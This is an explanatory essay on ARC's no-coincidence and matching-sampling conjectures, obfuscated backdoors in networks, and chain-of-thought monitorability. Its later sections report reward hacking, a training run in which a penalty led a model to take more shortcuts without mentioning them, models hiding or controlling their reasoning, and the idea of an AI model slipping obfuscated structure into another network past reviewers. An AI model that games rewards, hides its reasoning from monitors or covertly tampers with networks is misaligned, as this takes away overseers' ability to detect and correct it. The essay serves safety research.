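The conjecture presupposes that there is always an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect someone to discover why.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. One such gate flips a bit when two other bits are both 1. The circuit $C$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

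A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property by chance. Researchers conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are hard to distinguish from random shufflings of all possible inputs. In a true random shuffling, each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

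For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none do is $e^{-1024}$, or about $10^{-445}$. For some circuits none do, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a fast verifier $V$ exists that takes in a circuit and a piece of advice $\pi$ and works as follows:

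1. For every circuit with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The advice is weaker than a proof because $V$ may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies that every circuit that never outputs TRUE has a short proof of that fact. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ.

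ARC first tried simpler versions, including one where the coincidence was a circuit with a single output bit that always outputs 1. A verifier could test for this without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many deep random circuits also give the same output on every input, as Fink's networks of logic gates often do, so the property isn't surprising. Reversible circuits avoid this second problem because they never send two inputs to the same output.

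Obfuscation doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a designer obfuscates a circuit that never outputs TRUE to get $B$, then builds a reversible circuit that flips its last $n$ bits unless $B$ outputs TRUE on the first $n$. This reversible circuit has property $P$, and the designer can supply as advice the original circuit, the obfuscator's coin flips and the reason the original never outputs TRUE. The verifier runs the obfuscator again and checks that the result matches $B$. The conjecture requires only that such advice exist, even if nobody else could find it.

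### Matching random sampling

An auditor would want a way to find the advice, and numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no answers. ARC's later conjecture, the matching sampling principle, addresses the numerical estimates by comparing an explanation with random sampling. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is half a percentage point for a network that answers yes half the time.

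According to the principle, every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G$ that can match this accuracy in comparable time, given a suitable explanation. Any weights $\theta$ must have such an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$.

ARC's first version had a loophole, because $\pi$ could simply state the average output. ARC therefore split the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and required $G$ to estimate the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. In a language model, $c$ might be the first half of a prompt and $x$ the second half. There are far too many contexts to list an answer for each. The requirement becomes

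$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

where the right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling.

$G$ must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not defined formally. The working rule is that $G$ must never assume that outputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose the explanation $\pi$ suggests an average output of 0 over all $2^n$ inputs, but $G$ checks 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 on every one. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to think the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, $\pi$ has to include the reason.

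Some behavior has no reason behind it, so $G$ has to calculate it. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten matter, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation is that only the first ten bits matter, and $G$ uses its allotted time to check the combinations. If $G$ can't check them all in that time, it can do only slightly better than sampling.

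Structure can give an explanation a much larger advantage over sampling. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to measure the combined probability. An estimator that uses this structure can measure each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would far surpass it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

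The principle as stated guarantees only that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way to find it. For every training algorithm $T$ that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$, there must be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation $E(s)$. $E$ may take at most a constant multiple of $T$'s running time, and the accuracy requirement averages over seeds as well as contexts. $E$ can repeat the whole training run and extend its explanation each time a step changes the weights, so it never has to work backward from the finished network. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

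### When the training algorithm is an obfuscator

Suppose $T$ first learns a plain program, then obfuscates it and returns the result as the network's weights. $E$ receives the same seed, so it can repeat both stages and keep the plain program. It puts this program in the explanation, along with an account of how it works, and $G$ uses the explanation instead of the obfuscated weights. The plain program is shorter than its obfuscated version, so the explanation need not be too long. This does not break iO, because its guarantee covers only readers who lack the obfuscator's coin flips.

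The backdoor from ARC's theorem is just as easy to expose. An explainer with the attacker's coin flips has the key $K$ and the trigger $x^*$, so it can detect that the stored bit is wrong. ARC's 2026 research overview cites this kind of obfuscation as the reason to watch training. Extracting all of a model's knowledge from its finished weights would be infeasible in the worst case, but an explainer could record each new fact as the model learns it. If a harmful plan depended on chemistry that no human knows, the explanation would include that chemistry.

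However, the principle does not require $E$ to report such a backdoor. With 128-bit inputs, flipping one output changes the average by at most $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. Sampling would never detect this, so an estimator that ignored the backdoor would still match sampling. The hope of catching it depends on ARC's further expectation that good explanations will do much better than sampling when a network has structure. The requirement also averages over seeds, so it can hold even if one run in a billion produces a network that $E$ can't explain.

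Ordinary gradient descent is a harder case than a training algorithm with a built-in obfuscator because it has no stage at which a plain program exists for $E$ to copy. If obfuscated structure formed through millions of small changes to the weights, $E$ would have to follow it one change at a time, as in Christiano's 2022 argument. The conjecture implies that this is possible, but nobody has proved it.

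### Unlucky networks, one-way functions and ready-made programs

A training algorithm $T$ can also select a network for a property that nothing in the network's structure explains. Suppose each candidate network's average output is taken over 1,024 results that are effectively coin flips. A typical candidate averages close to 50%. If $T$ tries a million candidates and keeps the one with the highest average, that network will average about 58%, but nothing in its weights will explain the extra 8 percentage points.

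$E$ can output the fact that $T$ selected this network for its high average, but not a short argument that $G$ could check, so $G$ has to use that fact unverified. ARC accepts this because the principle already guarantees that the explanations are accurate on average. Making them checkable would require multiplying $G$'s time limit by about the number of weights, which is impractical for large networks. The lack of a check matters most to outside auditors. A developer who runs $E$ knows where the explanation came from, but a regulator who receives a network and an explanation from that developer may not be able to confirm that they match.

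One-way functions are a problem for one approach the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered, in which the explanation is an efficient compression of the weights, meaning a shorter program that can rebuild them quickly. The idea is that any structure in the weights should make them compressible, and that once the compressed version captures all the structure, methods designed for random weights should work on it. A footnote in ARC's post on random networks describes a case where this fails, a network that first applies a one-way function $h$ to its own weights and then uses the result.

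Suppose $T$ tries random weights until the first 30 bits of the one-way function's output, $h(\theta)$, are all zero, which takes about a billion attempts. Those zeros could affect the network's behavior. But the weights look random, and the only obvious way to use the pattern to shorten them is to repeat the search, which is too slow to count as efficient compression. ARC therefore suggests compressing $h(\theta)$ instead, since its description can leave out the zeros. This works here because anyone with the weights can calculate $h(\theta)$. But it means that no single part of the network is always the right one to compress, and $E$ has to use what $T$ was selecting for to find the structure.

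The hardest case for the conjecture is a program that someone obfuscated before training began. Suppose the training data contain an obfuscated circuit that always outputs TRUE, and the network learns to run it. $E$ has access to every step of training but not to the obfuscator's coin flips. Sampling quickly shows that the output is nearly always TRUE. A mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to generalize from samples, so without the coin flips it can only count the inputs it has checked, and it would do far worse than sampling.

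The principle is technically consistent with this example because it says only that for every $T$ there is an $E$. If the dataset is a fixed part of $T$, then $E$ can be different for each dataset, and one possible $E$ has the secret coin flips written into its code. But only the person who made the circuit could write that $E$. A version of the principle that developers could use would need a general method for constructing $E$ from $T$, and this example would be a serious problem for that version.

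ARC might treat the circuit's behavior as a fact about the outside world and learn it from samples. Its 2026 overview permits this for data, on the grounds that nobody has optimized nature to fool people, as gradient descent may have done with a model's weights. A footnote makes an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training data. An obfuscated circuit would come from a deliberate designer too. It is also unclear whether the circuit's behavior is a fact about the data or part of the network's computation, the distinction at issue in the dispute over brute facts.

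Current iO methods produce such enormous files that this is unlikely to happen soon. A more realistic problem is a network whose early training nobody recorded. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its explanation method and a company replied that it was only further training a model it had built years earlier. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. If the company had kept the seed and the data, it could instead repeat the original run with the explainer attached, but that would also cost as much as training the model again. A company that started from downloaded weights might not have that option.

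### ARC's plan and its progress by late 2026

ARC's 2026 overview describes a four-step plan for using these ideas to make a powerful AI system safe:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model is likely to receive, to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically.
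4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

The plan is attractive mainly because it would not require anyone to observe a catastrophic failure. ARC's successes so far have been with estimators for random networks and other random objects, which need no advice because they are random.

The first problem ARC solved under the matching sampling principle was to estimate what share of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every one of $k$ given random directions. With two given directions, the share depends only on the angle between them, so an estimator can calculate it without sampling. It is a quarter if they are perpendicular and a third if they are 60 degrees apart. For larger $k$, ARC's algorithm adds the given directions one at a time. At each step, it approximates the region within 90 degrees of all the directions added so far by a polynomial simple enough to handle quickly.

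*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson et al., 2026) extends this approach to other problems, such as estimating what share of possible inputs satisfy a random logical formula. Another concerns the permanent of a random matrix, a sum of products of its entries that is generally very hard to compute. None of these problems has learned or worst-case parameters, so the explanation can be empty. The same is true of cumulant propagation, the method that estimates a random network's average output from its weights. These results support the claim that mechanistic estimates can match sampling, but they don't test whether an explainer can keep up with training.

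ARC came closest to such a test in 2025, using a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights stays random, and gradient descent trains only the second. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because it tracks only the simplest statistical relationships between units, and the trained weights may make more complicated ones important. ARC's explanation instead contains tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes that an explainer can learn these tables in parallel with gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from the tables, and by November 2025 ARC could do this fast enough only for hidden layers that are enormous compared with the input.

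ARC compares the whole project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of gradient descent, so that it always points to the relationships that training has made important. In May 2026 ARC still had no such method and expected it to be much harder than the base case. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened a contest in June, also about random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates. The contest begins with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, a depth at which cumulant propagation had lost its clear advantage over sampling.

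ARC writes in its overview that it still has no non-trivial example of identifying structure that it fully understands, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag." It has also spent little time on real-world data or on deciding what behavior to train for. If the advice consists of ever longer and faster programs for producing the network, as the overview suggests, then watching a network's training and finding short recipes for it could give the same information.

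Matolcsi's doubts begin earlier, with the language needed to write the explanations. Mathematicians often use informal arguments of the kind ARC needs, which can be improved when someone points out more structure. For example, about one number in 13.8 near a million is prime. If the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 190. But $n$ and $n+2$ are either both even or both odd, and correcting for this and similar effects of other divisors changes the estimate to about one in 145. Mathematicians have a formal language for proofs, but they have never had one for arguments like this. Matolcsi considers creating one a frighteningly large task and notes that ARC had put it off to concentrate on neural networks.

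Matolcsi also doubts that every mathematical coincidence has a short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture worried him most. It says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple reason why. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was committed to the view that the conjecture either was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

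Christiano thinks the history of science supports ARC on this point, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every computational result that surprised them. He is less confident that an explanation is always about as easy to find as the phenomenon, and gives that less than a 50% chance. In 2026 he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi put the chance close to zero.

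Other groups have become less interested in complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. These decisions mostly reflect the urgency of other problems, so they are weak evidence against the conjecture, but they leave fewer people testing it.

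### What would refute the conjecture

Nobody is likely to prove or refute the no-coincidence conjecture soon. If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, so a complete refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which is a major open problem in computer science. ARC suspects that a proof of the conjecture may be impossible, because even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics may not be enough to rule out that some circuit has property $P$ by chance.

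A refutation that relies on a standard cryptographic assumption is more realistic. It would describe reversible circuits with property $P$ and show that, under the assumption, no short advice could distinguish them from most random circuits. ARC says such a result might lead it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the result only exploited a flaw in the conjecture's wording. The result would be only indirect evidence about neural networks, because ARC has not shown that explanations for circuits imply explanations for networks. One commenter proposed closing this gap by stating the conjecture directly about transformers, with unexpectedly low loss as the coincidence to be explained.

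The train-and-explain version would fail if some training algorithm produced behavior that sampling could measure but no comparably fast explainer could account for, even with every random bit of the training run. Ordinary obfuscation isn't such a case, because the random bits reveal the original program. The algorithm would have to create a hidden fact without ever computing it, and that fact would have to measurably change the network's average output. A large random matrix meets the first requirement, since someone who draws it knows every coin flip that went into it but still can't efficiently find the input changes that it shrinks almost to nothing. However, those changes have no effect on average behavior, so sampling can't detect them and the principle still holds.

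A theoretical counterexample might use a training algorithm that nobody would run, in which case it wouldn't show that gradient descent has the same problem. Critics and ARC would also have to agree on what "mechanistic" means. A loose definition would let an explainer succeed by disguised sampling, and a very strict one could make the principle false for uninteresting reasons.

Experiments could provide evidence sooner. ARC could train small networks on tasks with no outside data, record every step, and test whether any explainer produces estimates as good as sampling without using much more computation than training did. The explainer's computation should also grow no faster than training's as the networks get larger, and Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon a method that fails this scaling test. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this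 will become clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC could start with the 432-weight AlgZoo network, which it still can't explain.

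## Training that rewards concealment and models that act as designers

ARC's proposed experiments would use small networks and tasks chosen in advance. Developers of the largest models, meanwhile, have found that training can unintentionally reward a model for hiding its reasoning. This is relevant to premise 3, the claim that nothing in ordinary training rewards obfuscated structure.

Leading language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and automated monitors read it for signs of misbehavior. The models learn to reason this way partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models sometimes score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked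 to write a program may write one that returns the answers the test expects without computing them.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

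If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that shortcuts had become slightly less common, when they had become more common.

Hacking-related terms stayed roughly as frequent as at the start in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, and one pair of runs can't establish how strong the effect would be elsewhere.

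A made-up example shows how a penalty can reward concealment. Suppose a solution that passes the test earns 1 point, and a grader that reads the reasoning deducts 2 points whenever it detects a shortcut. It detects 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the others. A mentioned shortcut then earns an average of $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$ points, and an unmentioned one earns $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, they earn an average of 0.3 points, so training strengthens unmentioned shortcuts the most. Honest attempts would earn more than these shortcuts on an easier task where they succeed 70% of the time, because their average would rise to 0.7. The same penalty could therefore encourage concealment on hard tasks even if it encourages honesty on easy ones.

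A model can learn to conceal its shortcuts without planning to deceive anyone. Some attempts only need to leave out the incriminating words, as about one shortcut in nine did at the start of Google's run. Training rewards each omission immediately, so it can build the habit gradually, which it could not do with a cipher.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes. In some of the training of recent OpenAI models, graders had access to chains of thought. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same thing happened in about 8% of the training episodes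 of Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. A grader with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalize what is in it, so these incidents may have involved much weaker pressure than Google's. Still, premise 3 is a claim about what training rewards, and all three companies have at times been wrong about what their training could reward.

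### From hidden text to hidden weights

Google's accident does not contradict premise 3 as literally stated, because the premise concerns cryptographic structure in the weights. Training changed what Google's model wrote, so it changed the model's function and not just its implementation. The silent shortcuts were also not computationally hard to find, since Google identified enough of them to estimate their share. The accident refutes only the broader claim that ordinary training never rewards concealment of any kind.

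Training could directly reward hidden structure in the weights only if the score depended on what inspecting the network reveals. A developer could create this dependence by penalizing a model whenever an interpretability tool detected something suspicious in its internal activity. A plain implementation and an obfuscated implementation of the same function could then get different scores.

Even this would be weak pressure toward cryptography. The network only has to defeat that particular tool, which is far easier than defeating every efficient reader, and the pressure stops once the penalty reaches zero. If the developer kept switching to better tools, the pressure would continue, but each new tool that worked would show that the weights had not been cryptographically hidden up to that point. Training would probably make the network's ordinary opacity worse, until existing tools couldn't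 read it.

Training can also reward openness. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output in bits and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, its output has 1 bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always settles which answer will follow removes the whole bit, and reasoning that would fit either answer removes none of it.

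They tested this on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable for different reasons, one of which was training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. Like description length, the measure doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. In principle, reasoning in a fixed private code could determine the answer completely, and so score the full bit, even if a human reader couldn't understand any of it. The improved results with actual monitors suggest that this was not a serious problem in the experiments.

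### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model may also leave steps out of its chain of thought because it can do them without writing them down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what makes this more common in OpenAI's models. They used two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what their chain of thought shows.

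Reasoning that models don't write out improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Perplexity is $2^H$ for a loss of $H$ bits per token, so a model with a loss of 3 bits is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. The whole purpose of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is to lower perplexity by teaching a model to predict huge amounts of text.

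The link may exist because people leave steps out when they write. A textbook may state that 37 × 43 = 1,591 without showing the multiplication, and a model predicts those digits better if it can multiply internally. The ordinary training loss therefore rewards an ability that makes the model's written record less complete, even without a penalty or any intent to hide reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence for the link and argues that every leading laboratory should publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity.

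The evidence on control is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models were somewhat better, but more post-training (the stages after pretraining) quickly made models worse. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Differences between models may partly explain the conflicting results. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

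A model's architecture limits how much serial computation it can do without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. In a standard transformer, information only moves upward through the layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, a chain of dependent steps can be about $LT$ layers long, but no stretch of it longer than about $L$ can stay unwritten. For 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, the chain can be about a million layers long, with at most about 100 consecutive layers unwritten. A design that also passes its internal state from each token to the next could leave the entire chain unwritten.

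*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition precise enough to apply before training begins. A token counts as an interpretable step only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. It does not count if developers have added outputs with no such meaning or modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. By this measure, the depth of openly available models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. It would probably keep growing slowly if developers only scaled up standard transformers.

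OpenAI's Astra illustrates why depth is an incomplete measure of a model's unwritten reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Yet according to Sheffield and colleagues, Pachocki has also announced that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If both are right, a model can do much more unwritten reasoning at a similar depth, which fits the finding about perplexity. The depth measure would also have missed Google's accident, because it deliberately ignores ordinary post-training.

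Low depth doesn't rule out cryptography either. It limits long chains of reasoning, but a cipher doesn't have to use one. Under standard assumptions, some pseudorandom functions need only a small, fixed number of layers of simple threshold units.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. This is a growing problem for oversight, but it is different from obfuscation. When a model reasons without writing, it does so in its internal activity, and a developer can record every number of that activity. Leaving the reasoning unwritten does not by itself make those numbers cryptographically hard to read.

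### Designers that need not be human

According to the argument from simplicity bias, obfuscated structure would rarely arise without a deliberate designer. This is less reassuring now that the designer could be an AI model. AI models write much of the code at leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that reasoning models can carry out research projects, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that developers use AI systems to speed up AI research. Google found in October that parts of this research were becoming automated, but that humans remained involved and the overall process had not sped up significantly.

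Let $O$ be the event that a network contains cryptographically obfuscated structure, and $D$ the event that some designer, human or not, tries to put it there. Then

$$P(O) = P(D)\,P(O \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(O \mid \text{not } D).$$

Simplicity bias bears mainly on the last factor, which was about $10^{-2408}$ for a one-kilobyte obfuscator in the prior-odds calculation. If, to use invented figures, a model working on the next network has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to obfuscate it, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the total probability is about one in a billion. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which would still be far larger even if the exponent of 2,408 were a hundred times too large. An auditor who accepts the whole argument from simplicity bias therefore still knows very little about the total, which depends on who can interfere with the network and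 how likely they are to succeed.

To act as a designer, a model would need to control another network's weights, random numbers, training code or data. Being trained doesn't give it that control, because the optimizer calculates each update from the loss, and the model affects the result only through its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model has somewhat more influence because it learns from its own attempts, but it still doesn't control which weights change or by how much.

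Controlling only the training data would be a poor way to create cryptographic structure. A network trained on a program's outputs can learn at most the function the program computes, so the data would have to contain the obfuscated code itself.

Other kinds of opacity can spread more easily through training data, without a designer. Wang and colleagues found that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues worry that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, might teach a model with little opaque depth skills it could not have developed alone, including hiding messages in its written reasoning. They suggest that companies disclose any distillation from models with high opaque depth.

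A designer who controlled the weights or the training code could bypass gradient descent and any bias it has toward simple functions or robust weights. Lack of cryptographic knowledge may not be much of an obstacle, since researchers testing unreleased models have already found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Program size is a bigger obstacle. Current obfuscation methods produce enormous programs, and an AI designer would have to get one past whoever reviews the code and the finished model. Smaller constructions exist for special cases, such as the backdoor in random Fourier features, but that backdoor depends on a layer that training doesn't change. The findings at Google and OpenAI concern what models write, so they aren't evidence that a model has placed cryptographic structure in another network's weights.

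Developers can restrict which models may change training code or data, and check those models' work as they would check an outside contractor's. A record of a network's training would help against an AI designer only if it also covered the earlier work of the models that prepared the run, because they could have run an obfuscator then and deleted the random bits it used. Redwood Research expects human oversight to be spread thin over increasing amounts of potentially untrusted and sloppy AI labor, which would make such a record harder to keep and check.
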